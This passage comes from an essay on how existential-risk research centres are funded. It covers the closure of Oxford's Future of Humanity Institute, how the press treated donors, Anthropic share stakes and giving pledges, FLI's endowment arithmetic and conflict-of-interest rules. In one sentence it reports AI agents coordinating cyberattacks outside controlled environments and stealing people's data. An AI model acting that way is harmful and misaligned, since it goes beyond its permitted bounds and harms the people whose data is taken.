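FHI's attempt was understandable, since Open Philanthropy had an obvious interest in seeing its grant spent. But a university is supposed to stop donors from interfering in how it runs its departments, and a donor's appeal on behalf of one institute could look like interference. The appeal also bypassed the faculty members whose cooperation FHI needed for every appointment.

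FHI's relations with the university worsened in August 2021, when Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built the scholars' program, resigned. In a letter to Bostrom that he shared with staff and some allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom thought it was well meant but said it "set us back administratively by about a year".

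Looking for a way out, FHI's senior staff discussed joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics, leaving the university altogether, and appointing a chief executive to manage the institute while Bostrom directed research. Staff were reluctant to give up the connection with Oxford. They suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the move to Physics, but Ough does not independently confirm this.

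### Oxford's explanation and FHI's own faults

The university has said little in public. A spokesperson quoted in the Oxford Times said that Oxford regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after such a review. The spokesperson acknowledged FHI's contribution and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. Bostrom called the closure "death by bureaucracy". He told Ough that the university's stated reason was that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI.

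He also asked whether the closure was connected to a racist email he had written in 1996, which became public in January 2023. The university had suspended him while it investigated, and in August 2023 it concluded that he did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere. The university told him the email was not the reason for closing FHI. The freeze had started more than two years before the email became public, so the email can't have caused the original dispute, though it may have worsened it.

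Most of the detailed evidence comes from FHI's side. Chris Timpson, who became the faculty's chair in 2018, declined to speak to Ough. Ough's history appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine that discloses funding from Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest donor. But Ough and some former FHI staff also report plenty that reflects badly on FHI.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who spent four years at FHI, is the harshest of them. He thought the biggest cause of the outcome was probably Bostrom's "garden variety incompetence" in managing the relationship with the faculty. He said both sides contributed to the breakdown, and that FHI praised its administrators for working absurdly long hours when it could have fixed the problems that made those hours necessary. He believed he had partly repaired relations with the faculty and the Oxford Martin School while he was at FHI. If he is right, the conflict was avoidable, at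 least in the early years.

Some of FHI's offenses were trivial. The university reprimanded staff for using Gmail instead of its own email system and for traveling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, which left the faculty paying the monthly bill. None of this would justify closing an institute, but each incident gave busy administrators another reason to see FHI as a nuisance. Sandberg concedes that FHI invested too little in university politics and made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford.

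FHI and the faculty also disagreed about what counted as good work. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued widely cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Large private gifts probably increased this difference by removing much of the pressure on FHI to write for other philosophers. Independence from academic funders may therefore have weakened FHI's position with its academic host.

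### Depending on a donor and depending on a host

A university center can spend only as much in a year as its donors will give and its host will let it use. Donors set the limit in FHI's early years, but after 2020 Oxford did, and a larger gift could add little or nothing. In the summer of 2022 some FHI staff were traveling to the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was planning his giving, but his money couldn't have lifted a hiring freeze even if his fortune had been real.

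The usual measures of funding concentration don't account for a university's power to block gifts. If all of a center's gifts pass through one faculty's accounts, that faculty can stop them all, even if the center has ten equal donors.

GPI belonged to the same faculty as FHI, shared a building with it and had the same main donor. It was still hiring after FHI had to stop, so neither the donor nor the faculty's ordinary rules can fully explain what happened to FHI. Ough describes GPI as less zany and easier for other academics to understand, which probably helped. But GPI closed only fifteen months after FHI, so good relations with a host do not guarantee survival.

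Replacing a host is usually harder than replacing a donor. A shrimp charity that loses Good Ventures can keep its staff and name while it looks for money elsewhere, even if it has little chance of finding enough. A university center that leaves its host has to find a new employer for its staff and give up the university's name. The Centre for the Governance of AI left its university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions, and it has outlasted both institutes.

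## Does it matter to the public who pays?

FHI closed after a dispute with its university, not with a donor. But the Oxford Times began its April 2024 report on the closure by saying that Oxford had shut an institute that once received money from Elon Musk, and named the institute only in the next sentence.

Learning who paid for a piece of research can give readers good reason to want it checked more carefully, but not to conclude that it is wrong.

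### What a donor's name tells a reader

Anyone who remembers school algebra can check Thorstad's formula for the value of the future, (1 − r)/r, so it doesn't matter who paid his salary. Most of what the centers publish is harder to check. An estimate of the chance of an engineered pandemic depends on which evidence the researchers looked for, whom they asked and what they left out. A reader who can't repeat that work has to trust the researchers, so it helps to know whether any of their funders preferred a particular answer.

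Who funds a center could matter to its readers, as an invented example shows. Suppose a reader thinks a danger is equally likely to be serious or minor, and then reads a report on it from one of two centers. The first center has no stake in the answer. The second has a donor who prefers alarming findings, so it calls a minor danger serious more often than the first does.

| | Reports "serious" when the danger is serious | Reports "serious" when it is minor | Reader's estimate that it is serious, after a report of "serious" | The same, after a report of "minor" |
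|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center with no stake | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Center whose donor prefers alarm | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |

The 61 percent comes from dividing 0.95 by 0.95 + 0.60. The second center's warning is still more likely to be right than wrong, but it should change the reader's view much less. Its reassurance should change the reader's view more, because it goes against what the donor wanted to hear. By the same reasoning, the papers GPI published against the case for existential-risk work deserve a little extra weight. Nobody knows the real error rates of any of the centers, so readers can't use this example to calculate how large the discount should be.

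### How readers respond when they learn the funder

The best evidence on how people actually react to funding sources comes from medicine. In an experiment published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent 503 American doctors summaries of trials of three invented drugs, and 269 replied. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company as the funder, named the National Institutes of Health (the main US public funder of medical research), or didn't mention funding.

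The odds that a doctor was willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when a company had paid for the trial as when the public funder had. If half the doctors would have prescribed it after a publicly funded trial, about a third would have done so after an identical trial funded by a company. Naming a company cut the odds by about a third compared with naming no funder. The doctors trusted rigorous trials more than weak ones, but they marked down rigorous trials for company funding just as they did weak ones.

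Adding respectable partners may not help much either. John Besley and colleagues asked people in 2017 to judge hypothetical health research partnerships. Including a company made a partnership look less fair, and adding other kinds of partner did little to offset this. A center with one notorious donor and ten uncontroversial ones might have the same problem.

Disclosure can even leave people worse off. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. Advisers without this incentive suggested about $16 on average. Those with it suggested about $20 if they didn't have to disclose it and about $24 if they did. Disclosure seems to have made the advisers feel freer to exaggerate. The guessers discounted the advice when they knew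 about the incentive, but not by enough.

None of these experiments involved existential risk, and their results apply to it only in part. Donors to the centers seldom have as direct a stake in the results as a drug company does. The doctors also had a summary of the methods. A newspaper reader usually has much less information when a center warns about AI, so the donor's name could influence the reader more. Readers may also react to the name for reasons unrelated to bias, such as their opinion of Musk's politics.

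### Which donors the press named

When FHI closed, the Oxford Times named Musk as a funder, and 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* also singled him out. This was a poor guide to who paid for FHI, since Musk's only documented money for the institute came through the 2015 grant competition and Open Philanthropy gave it more than ten times as much. But far more people have heard of Musk than of Moskovitz, and FHI was still known for Musk's money nine years later, long after spending it.

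The press treated the donors more harshly after FTX failed in November 2022. Two years earlier, Kahn had profiled Tallinn in *Fortune* as the investor who had "arguably done the most" about the threat from AI. Kahn treated his habit of giving away cryptocurrency mainly as an accounting problem for the recipient.

*Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI*, published by the British magazine spiked in December 2023, argued that the field would have "languished in obscurity" without billionaires such as Moskovitz and the "convicted crypto-fraudster" Bankman-Fried, and that their money made it respectable. The claim about obscurity doesn't fit FHI, which had been at Oxford for more than a decade before it received money from either man, but it is fairer about the field's later growth. Naming the two donors together also made Moskovitz look worse, though he had no part in the fraud.

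FTX was still a standard comparison in 2026. When Anthropic sold shares to the public that November, *Effective Altruism’s big payday* (Stock, 2026) and *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) both treated the sale as a story about effective altruism, the movement Bankman-Fried had belonged to.

FTX's collapse doesn't fully explain the change in tone. ChatGPT came out the same month, and reporters who had ignored AI risk as a curiosity now had reason to ask who was behind the idea. A magazine profile and a polemic would also differ in tone in any year.

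### The investigations in Washington and London

In September 2023 Politico's Laurie Clarke reported that people who feared an AI catastrophe were shaping the plans of Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister. A month later, Politico's investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The article suggested that the fellows' focus on catastrophe might crowd out other worries and benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network.

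A later Politico article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, added that Open Philanthropy funded staff in all three Senate offices that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had picked to look into AI. More than half a dozen skeptical researchers told Politico that this was skewing how policymakers discussed AI. One person quoted in the article called the money for AI policy fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided".

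These reports were about policy work, not the five research centers, but they involved the same main donor. Their main facts seem sound. However, Lazzaro's (2023) summary of the first one for *Fortune* added that the influence was "covert", which is hard to reconcile with the foundation publishing most of its grants. It would be fairer to say that a visitor to a senator's office had no easy way to know who was paying the adviser they met.

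Open Philanthropy's spokesman stressed that the foundation was separate from the fellows, whom an outside organization, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, recruited and placed. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that a billionaire was instructing congressional staff, but a weaker one to the complaint about lopsided money, because choosing which advisers to fund also affects the advice Congress hears.

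It is also unclear whether the companies gained. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that some of the new groups with similar backing wanted limits on the development of advanced models. Such limits would cost the leading companies money, but strict licensing might cost their smaller rivals even more, so both sides could cite the same proposals as evidence.

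Two years later, in October 2025, the foundation conceded part of the criticism. It acknowledged holding a "concentrated share" of philanthropic money for AI safety and asked other donors to help "correct our blind spots", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Transformer, an AI news site, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

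### Gebru and Torres's case against the field

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further than Politico did. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, introduces their paper on a page titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The page says big technology companies are "throwing money" at artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do almost any mental task a person can).

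Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the effort to build artificial general intelligence descend from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They say the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, while the builders use talk of safety and benefiting humanity to avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks, which other people can test properly. On this view, rich technologists who fund research on extinction are part of the same project as the AI companies, because their money makes a speculative future look like a scientific subject and draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming.

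Crary (2026), in *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*, recounts that Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Four years later he introduced the term "existential risk", which covered threats to humanity's potential to become posthuman. But an idea's origins, though relevant, don't determine what people do with it now, and CSER's staff can study volcanoes without sharing the transhumanist goal.

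Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* replies that Torres's real quarrel may be with analytic moral philosophy, which is full of repugnant thought experiments that have nothing to do with these movements. The reply is fair about the thought experiments but doesn't address the funding. Philosophers who write about trolley problems seldom have a billionaire paying to expand their field. Asterisk is itself funded by Open Philanthropy, which is a reason to read the reply with some care but not to think it mistaken.

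The claim about attention is the easiest to test. In a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people. They showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants were consistently more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

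This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument, but it doesn't cover grants or legislators' time, where a dollar or an hour spent on one subject is unavailable for another. Campos and Schiff found that philanthropy for extreme AI risks was unusually focused on technical rather than social problems, which is closer to the critics' concern.

Technology money has also paid for some work on present harms. In 2018 and 2020, Tallinn donated cryptocurrency worth about $750,000 to Faculty AI, a London company, for a program on issues such as bias, privacy and transparency. He told Kahn that making today's systems easier to understand might also make smarter-than-human systems safer to deploy. His investment firm owned just under 9 percent of Faculty.

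The word "distant" is also less accurate now than it used to be. The New York Times article that Jacobine quotes mentions recent episodes in which AI agents coordinated their own cyberattacks outside controlled environments. If an AI agent steals someone's data, that person is harmed now, by the kind of system that safety researchers have long warned about.

### Do the centers serve the companies?

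Of the five centers, only FLI really campaigns against the companies it is supposed to be helping, though people who defend the field often reply that centers in general do. FLI called for a pause in 2023 and a ban on superintelligence in 2025, and no AI company would pay for that out of self-interest. CSER and CFI publish research that companies may dislike, but they are academic centers and don't run such campaigns.

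The reply also doesn't answer part of the criticism. A campaign to stop a company from building something all-powerful still implies that the company could build it, which may help it raise money. Gebru and Torres would rather people doubted the goal. The strength of their argument depends largely on whether the companies exaggerate their claims about their systems, and AI's progress since 2023 has made it harder to argue that they do.

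Donors also don't support every group that opposes the companies. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group because its grantmakers "serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer. Her evidence for that motive isn't public, and a funder might turn down a protest group for many reasons. Still, FLI could pay for its campaigns with Buterin's unconditional gift, while a group without such a gift has to persuade donors, some of whom have a stake in the companies it is protesting against.

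### Tallinn's shares in DeepMind and Anthropic

Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, one of the most ambitious companies building AI, and sat on its board. Google did not buy the company until 2014, so he still had money in it when he helped found CSER in 2012 to study the dangers of AI.

The dates in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* suggest that Tallinn was worried about AI before he invested in DeepMind, although Kahn wrote that the investment was what first made him worry. Tallinn was a skeptic until a four-hour conversation in March 2009 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and DeepMind did not exist until the following year. If the dates are right, he invested because he was worried.

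He said he invested "to displace money that doesn't care". An AI company that needs capital will get it from someone, and he thought a worried shareholder was better than an indifferent one. He later led a $124m funding round for Anthropic for the same reason. He was glad to see a company focused on safety, but he told Semafor that "this is proliferation", since another competitor might speed up the race. He did not take a board seat, and argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of Yudkowsky's institute who worked at Open Philanthropy.

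By 2023 Tallinn thought the plan had failed. Anthropic had not signed FLI's call for a pause, saying it didn't sign petitions as a matter of policy. He still considered it the most careful of the companies but was no longer sure that anyone should be doing such work. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, he said that individual stakeholders had less and less say at Anthropic as it grew, and that he had played no direct part in its decision to hold back a powerful model called Mythos. Tallinn has lost most of the influence that justified the investment, while his shares have become far more valuable. Hsu cited an AI system's estimate that the stake was worth $10bn, which Tallinn did not confirm.

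His conduct at FLI is some evidence that his shares don't determine his positions. A skeptic could say that the six-month pause would have helped Anthropic, which was behind OpenAI in 2023 and could have used the time to catch up. The 2025 statement is harder to explain by self-interest, because investors value AI companies highly partly for what superintelligence might earn.

### Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic

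Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic and served as a board observer, who attends meetings but can't vote. He said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing". This can't have affected Open Philanthropy's largest grant to FHI, which was made in 2018, before Anthropic was founded in 2021.

Wise (2026), in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, quotes Moskovitz as saying that the shares, which the couple gave to an unnamed nonprofit, are "entirely in our foundation". "Our foundation" would normally mean Good Ventures. Its latest tax filing reports $10.1bn in assets and doesn't name Anthropic, but the filing groups private investments under general headings, so it doesn't show whether Good Ventures holds the shares.

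*Forbes* estimated the donated stake at no more than 0.8 percent of Anthropic. At the $1.5tn valuation of November's share offering, the stake would be worth up to $12bn, more than all the assets listed in the filing.

The couple can no longer profit from the shares they gave away, but grantees still have an interest in the share price. If the nonprofit held $12bn of Anthropic stock and gave away 5 percent of its value each year, it would make $600m of grants, or $300m if the share price halved. Every group hoping for a grant would be slightly better off when Anthropic does well. The incentive is weak for any one center, because a critical paper from Cambridge is unlikely to move the share price. It could matter more for a whole field deciding whether to support a long halt in AI development.

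Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, turned this worry into an accusation in September 2026. He claimed that alarm about AI raised the value of Moskovitz's shares, and that the shares then helped fund METR, a nonprofit that tests Anthropic's models and, in Bass's view, reviews them too kindly. His post drew nearly 5 million views. Wise repeats the accusation but says his outlet, Protos, had not checked it.

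Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says the shares did not go to Coefficient, and nobody has shown that money from them reached METR. Bass would also need examples of METR treating Anthropic leniently. One personal tie is better established. Holden Karnofsky, who used to approve Open Philanthropy's grants with Tuna, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at the company.

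### The money from Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic's share offering made many more people in the field's social circle rich. All seven of the company's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, and the value of the pledged shares has risen quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Basis | Value of the founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|
| February | Private valuation of $380bn | about $38bn |
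| October | Latest private share price | nearly $80bn |
| November | Price in the public offering | $112bn |

The first figure, from Transformer, relies on an outside estimate of the founders' holdings. The second comes from *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), which notes that the company's filing calls the pledge voluntary and revocable. The value nearly tripled in nine months, and it could also fall by two-thirds. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) adds that Anthropic matches employees' gifts at up to three to one, which makes still more giving depend on the share price.

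Anthropic also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, which would be worth about $75bn at the offering price, into a public benefit fund (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Little of this wealth has reached charities so far. Pollard reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, although the company let current and former staff sell up to $6bn of shares in February 2026.

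This is a problem for anyone who studies AI companies. Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has said that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the sort of nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A member of the effective altruism forum, quoted by Transformer, warned that critics could easily portray groups that took the money as "a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders". The medical experiments suggest that the public would believe this even of groups whose work was good.

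Organizations have different policies on taking money from AI companies and their employees. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, though it accepts free use of the companies' models for testing. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Transformer's publisher, also refuses personal donations from employees of the leading AI companies. Epoch AI, which tracks AI's capabilities, accepts money from large AI companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on donations from employees of the leading companies when Transformer asked in early 2026.

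There is no sign that CSER, CFI or FLI has received or turned down a gift from Anthropic's founders or employees. FHI and GPI closed too early to face the choice. FLI's rule against taking AI companies' money doesn't settle whether it should accept a personal donation from an engineer who works for one. CFI may face a harder decision than the others, because it studies AI companies' products and its ten years of Leverhulme funding are ending just as Anthropic's employees become free to donate.

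## Which arrangements make a center less dependent?

FLI can refuse money from AI companies partly because it can draw on its own capital. Most centers can't, and they have tried cheaper protections, such as matching gifts, permanent university posts and a wider spread of donors. Many of these arrangements shift some of a center's dependence from one funder to someone else.

### Living on capital

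The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says that "funds functioning as an endowment" covered the gap between its income and spending in 2025, when it describes its fundraising as "limited". It spent $46.2m that year, more than two and a half times the $17.4m that ProPublica lists for 2024. FLI gave $26.7m of the 2025 total to other charities and spent the remaining $19.5m on its own work, including $5.8m for media and outreach and $5m for staff.

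The audited accounts of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) show how limited its fundraising was. The Lightcone Foundation, which holds a large part of what remains of Buterin's gift, gave FLI $45.2m. All other donors together gave $36,821, which would fund FLI for about seven hours.

FLI is less dependent than the usual measures suggest. Its sum of squared shares is about 0.99, close to the maximum of 1, and at the end of the year it had only about a month's spending available in its own accounts. But FLI's founders set up the foundation to hold this money, and FLI's executive director sits on the foundation's board. The money is FLI's own savings, which measures of concentration count as coming from an outside donor.

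How long such savings last depends on their size, the yearly spending and the investment return. Suppose a center has capital E, earns a real return r (the return after inflation) and spends S at the end of each year. After one year it has E(1 + r) − S. Repeating this for n years and setting the remainder to zero gives

n = −ln(1 − rE/S) / ln(1 + r)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the yearly return rE is at least as large as S, the money never runs out, so a center that wants to spend S forever needs capital of S/r.

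As an illustration, $400m in capital earning 5 percent a year would last about 12 years if spending were $46m a year. Sustaining that spending forever would require $920m. At a 3 percent return, the $400m would last about 10 years, and sustaining the spending forever would require more than $1.5bn.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) probably has less than $400m, because its grants in 2022, the year it moved the capital out of its own accounts, totaled $372.7m, according to its *2023 financial statement*. The Lightcone Foundation held $147.7m at the end of 2022, the latest year for which Siviq has a filing, and has since given FLI about $70m. If the foundation's investments earned 5 percent a year and no other money came in or went out, it had about $99m left at the end of 2025. At 15 percent, which is plausible because stock markets rose strongly in those years, it had about $150m.

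| Capital | Years at FLI's full 2025 spending ($46m) | Years if FLI stopped giving grants ($19.5m) |
|---|---|---|
| $99m | 2.3 | 6.0 |
| $150m | 3.6 | 10.0 |
| $400m | 11.7 | Forever |
| $920m | Forever | Forever |

FLI says Buterin's gift provides "long-term stability", but at the 2025 rate of spending the foundation's money would run out between 2028 and 2030, though FLI may be able to draw on other capital that doesn't appear in these filings. The fast spending may be deliberate, since an organization that expects superintelligence within a few years has little reason to save for later decades.

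The main drawback of an endowment is that it gives a center less to spend each year than a grant of the same size spent over a few years. If FHI had been able to invest its whole £13.3m grant of 2018 at 5 percent, it would have had £665,000 a year forever, about two-thirds of its budget at the time. The grant instead offered up to £4.5m a year for three years. A donor who thought the next decade was unusually dangerous would reasonably have preferred to have the money spent sooner.

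An endowment also frees a center such as FLI from having to keep persuading donors that its work is worth funding. This protects FLI from a donor's bad judgment, but it also removes an outside check on FLI's own mistakes. FLI's directors are best placed to prevent those mistakes, and its board overlaps with the foundation's. According to the foundation's 2022 filing, the foundation's president and treasurer also have a family relationship.

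### Matching gifts and permanent posts

CSER's five-year salary grant from the Isaac Newton Trust came with matching money from philanthropists. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes described the combined funding as moving CSER from a "start-up" to an established research group. In a one-for-one match, each side pays half, so a center can't end up with a single funder for that work.

Matching ties two gifts together. Suppose a trust gives a center £200,000 a year on condition that a private donor gives the same. If the private donor leaves and the center can't find another, it may lose £400,000 a year. The accounts would show two equal funders, although either could end the arrangement. Matching is most useful early on, when the first donor's promise can persuade a second to give.

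Researchers in permanent university posts, like Cambridge's new assistant professors, can criticize donors with less risk to themselves. They still depend on the university, which decides whom to appoint and how much they teach.

A center can also ask a donor to endow a post, as Feinberg endowed one at CSER. A research post at FHI cost £77,000 a year in 2014, including overheads. At that cost and a 5 percent return, endowing one post would require about £1.5m, and endowing ten would require about £15m, which is more than FHI's largest grant.

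### Why fast-growing centers end up with one main donor

More donors would make a center safer, but they are hard to find and take time to look after. The essay *Funding Diversification is a Tradeoff* favors having several donors but argues that diversifying almost always involves a tradeoff. Asking a center's keenest donor for more money is usually quicker and less stressful than approaching a new one.

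Diversification can also limit a center's size. Suppose three donors like a center, but two think it should spend no more than $3m a year, while the third would support a budget of $8m. At $3m, each can pay a third. If the center grows to $8m and the first two keep giving $1m each, the third must supply the other $6m, or 75 percent of the budget. The center comes to depend on one donor simply by growing as large as that donor will support. *Funding Diversification is a Tradeoff* therefore suggests that the most diversified groups are often those kept small by something other than a lack of money.

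FHI's history after 2018 fits this well. CSER stayed smaller and had more donors, though they were less varied than a list of them suggests. Three of the ten funders that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes name had close ties to Tallinn: FLI, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, through which he had made grants.

The centers cannot all become less dependent by competing for the same donors. If Coefficient Giving supplies 56 percent of the field's money, then the centers' average dependence on it, weighted by budget, is also 56 percent. One center can reduce its own dependence by winning over other donors, but if those donors would otherwise have given to a second center, the second becomes more dependent. The average falls only if other donors give more to the field or Coefficient gives less.

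### The Centre for the Governance of AI leaves Oxford

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began inside FHI and left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit, according to GovAI. It left partly because of Oxford's restrictions on FHI. GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, also had the chance of a senior job at DeepMind, and the university said that he could not hold both posts. GovAI's status as an Oxford center depended on his appointment, so it had to leave.

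GovAI had already considered leaving, because a nonprofit would have much less administration and could do more kinds of work. After the move it could hire for itself, and it planned a conference, student prizes and possibly a grants program. It kept its offices in the same building as FHI and GPI, and while it was setting up, it still relied on the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, for its legal status.

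GovAI didn't gain a wider range of donors by becoming independent. The EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* lists nearly $3m from Open Philanthropy, more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds as of July 2022. Open Philanthropy gave about 80 percent of that total, but its true share was somewhat lower because the list omits at least one early funder, the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Ajeya Cotra, who worked for Open Philanthropy, was also on GovAI's first advisory board.

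GovAI already relied on Open Philanthropy's money when it was part of FHI, so the move ended its dependence on Oxford without making it much more dependent on its donor. The move was probably worthwhile. FHI, which had the same main donor, stayed at Oxford and closed less than three years later.

The move did remove a safeguard. Whatever Oxford's reasons were, its refusal would have stopped an employee of an AI company from leading an Oxford center that studied how governments should regulate such companies. A member of the effective altruism forum raised this concern when GovAI announced its plans. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict of interest would stay out of the relevant decisions, and that it wanted a board without a majority from industry, policy or academia. It also took no money from private companies. When it relaunched, Dafoe was its president and an adviser, and Ben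 Garfinkel, an FHI researcher, ran it.

### FLI's rules for donors and directors

A center can also decide in advance whose money it won't take. FLI refuses donations from large technology companies, from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, and from any government. These rules should make its campaigns for AI regulation more credible. They also rule out public grants like the one FHI won from the European Research Council, which a center without FLI's capital might not be able to afford to turn down.

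FLI says Buterin has "no formal or informal role" in its decisions. Outsiders can't check private conversations, but FLI's public disagreement with him suggests the claim is true. Tallinn, by contrast, is both a past donor and a director.

The Future of Life Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) covers Tallinn and the other directors. A director who may have a conflict must tell the board and provide the relevant facts, then leave while the others decide whether a conflict exists. If they find one, the director must also stay out of the final discussion of the transaction and the vote on it. The remaining directors may approve the transaction only after considering whether it is fair and whether the institute could reasonably get better terms.

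These rules are mainly about private benefit, a current issue at FLI because in 2025 it paid one director $470,826 through its payroll and another $333,185 in consulting fees. Under the policy, anyone who gets a substantial part of their income from FLI must stay out of decisions about pay, which probably leaves three of the five directors to decide it.

The policy applies less clearly to Tallinn's shares in Anthropic. Its examples concern transactions, such as FLI buying something from a company that a director partly owns, and a campaign to ban superintelligence isn't a transaction. But its definition of a potential conflict covers any financial interest that might influence a director's judgment, or appear to. On a plain reading, Tallinn should disclose his stake when the board discusses such a campaign, and the other directors should decide whether he can take part. FLI has to record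 these discussions in its minutes, but it doesn't appear to publish the minutes.

The policy has a larger gap on donors. It applies to directors, officers, committee members and staff, so it has no procedure for when an outside donor presses FLI to change its position. It also doesn't treat serving on the board of another charity with the same donors as a conflict in itself. This matters at FLI because its executive director sits on the boards of seven other nonprofits.

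### How Oxford vets gifts

Researchers at a university center can't make the final decision to accept a large gift. Oxford accepts money only if it will not influence the university's decisions, interfere with teaching and research, or harm the university's reputation, according to its *Donations and research funding*. The university also checks for links to crime, bribery and terrorism, and generally refuses donors active in the tobacco industry.

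Oxford accepts money from oil and gas companies on certain conditions. It typically receives about £3m a year in research funding and £2m in gifts from the fossil fuel sector, according to the University of Oxford's *Guidance for accepting University research funding and donations related to fossil fuels* (2022). The money must fund work that is unrelated to extracting fossil fuels or that speeds the move away from carbon, and the donor must have a credible plan to reach net zero by 2050.

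At Oxford, a university committee reviews all significant new funders and gifts. Cherwell (2025), the student newspaper, calls the process opaque and reports that some very large donors remain anonymous to the public. This anonymity makes the review less useful, because readers can't allow for a donor's interests without knowing who the donor is.

Vetting mainly protects a center's reputation, and it is limited to what people know at the time. In early 2022 a committee checking FTX would have found a celebrated company with well-known investors. Oxford's published criteria also set no limit on how much of a center's income may come from one donor. A donor could therefore pass every test and still provide so much of the income that the center could not survive without them.

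Oxford also charges for its fundraising. According to the University of Oxford's *Donor Charter*, it takes 2.5 percent of each gift made since August 2024, with the charge capped at £250,000. On a £2m gift the charge is £50,000, nearly enough to cover one researcher's basic costs at FHI for a year in 2014.

### Cremer's proposals for shared control

All these arrangements leave donors in charge of their own money, which Carla Zoe Cremer wanted to change. She had called for breaking up big funding bodies in "Democratising Risk". After the dispute over that paper, some funders said they wanted to support criticism, and she sent them a list of reforms, *EA Structural Reforms*.

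Some of the reforms would cost little. Cremer wanted every organization to list its funders on its website, grantmakers to report conflicts of interest in detail, and whistleblowers to have legal and financial support. She also suggested a "counter foundation" to pay for investigative journalism and research critical of the movement's charities. Its minimum budget would rise with the movement's grants.

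Her most demanding proposal was that each center should halve its reliance on effective altruist funders within five years. She argued that this would force the centers to convince outsiders that their work was good and relevant. The target would have been hard to meet for a center like FHI, with £4.5m a year from Open Philanthropy and £1m from others. To cut Open Philanthropy's share from 82 percent to 41 percent, FHI would have had to raise its other income to about £3.2m to keep the same budget, or shrink its budget to about £1.7m.

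Cremer also wanted the movement to make funding decisions collectively within five years. She proposed starting with small sums in a safe subject to compare ways of voting. Meanwhile, randomly chosen members would review the decisions of an existing grant committee. Subject experts would always take part, and a public debate would come before each vote.

*The EA community does not own its donors’ money*, a January 2023 essay, objected that nobody could make a donor agree to this. Grantees could threaten to refuse Open Philanthropy's money together, but perhaps hundreds of people would have to risk their jobs, and the threat would frighten away new donors. The essay also argued that Open Philanthropy's leaders understood the important questions much better than members chosen by lottery would. The essay accepted more community input at EA Funds, which belongs to a movement charity rather than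 a private foundation.

Moskovitz replied that he had seriously considered Cremer's idea but couldn't see who would get to vote. He had asked Justin Rosenstein, his co-founder at the software company Asana, who favors choosing decision-makers by lottery. Rosenstein thought it couldn't be done well unless the voters were the residents of a place or the whole world, because otherwise people could join just to gain control of the money. Alexander Berger added that the usual moral arguments for democracy would support giving a say to far more people than the members of one self-selected movement.

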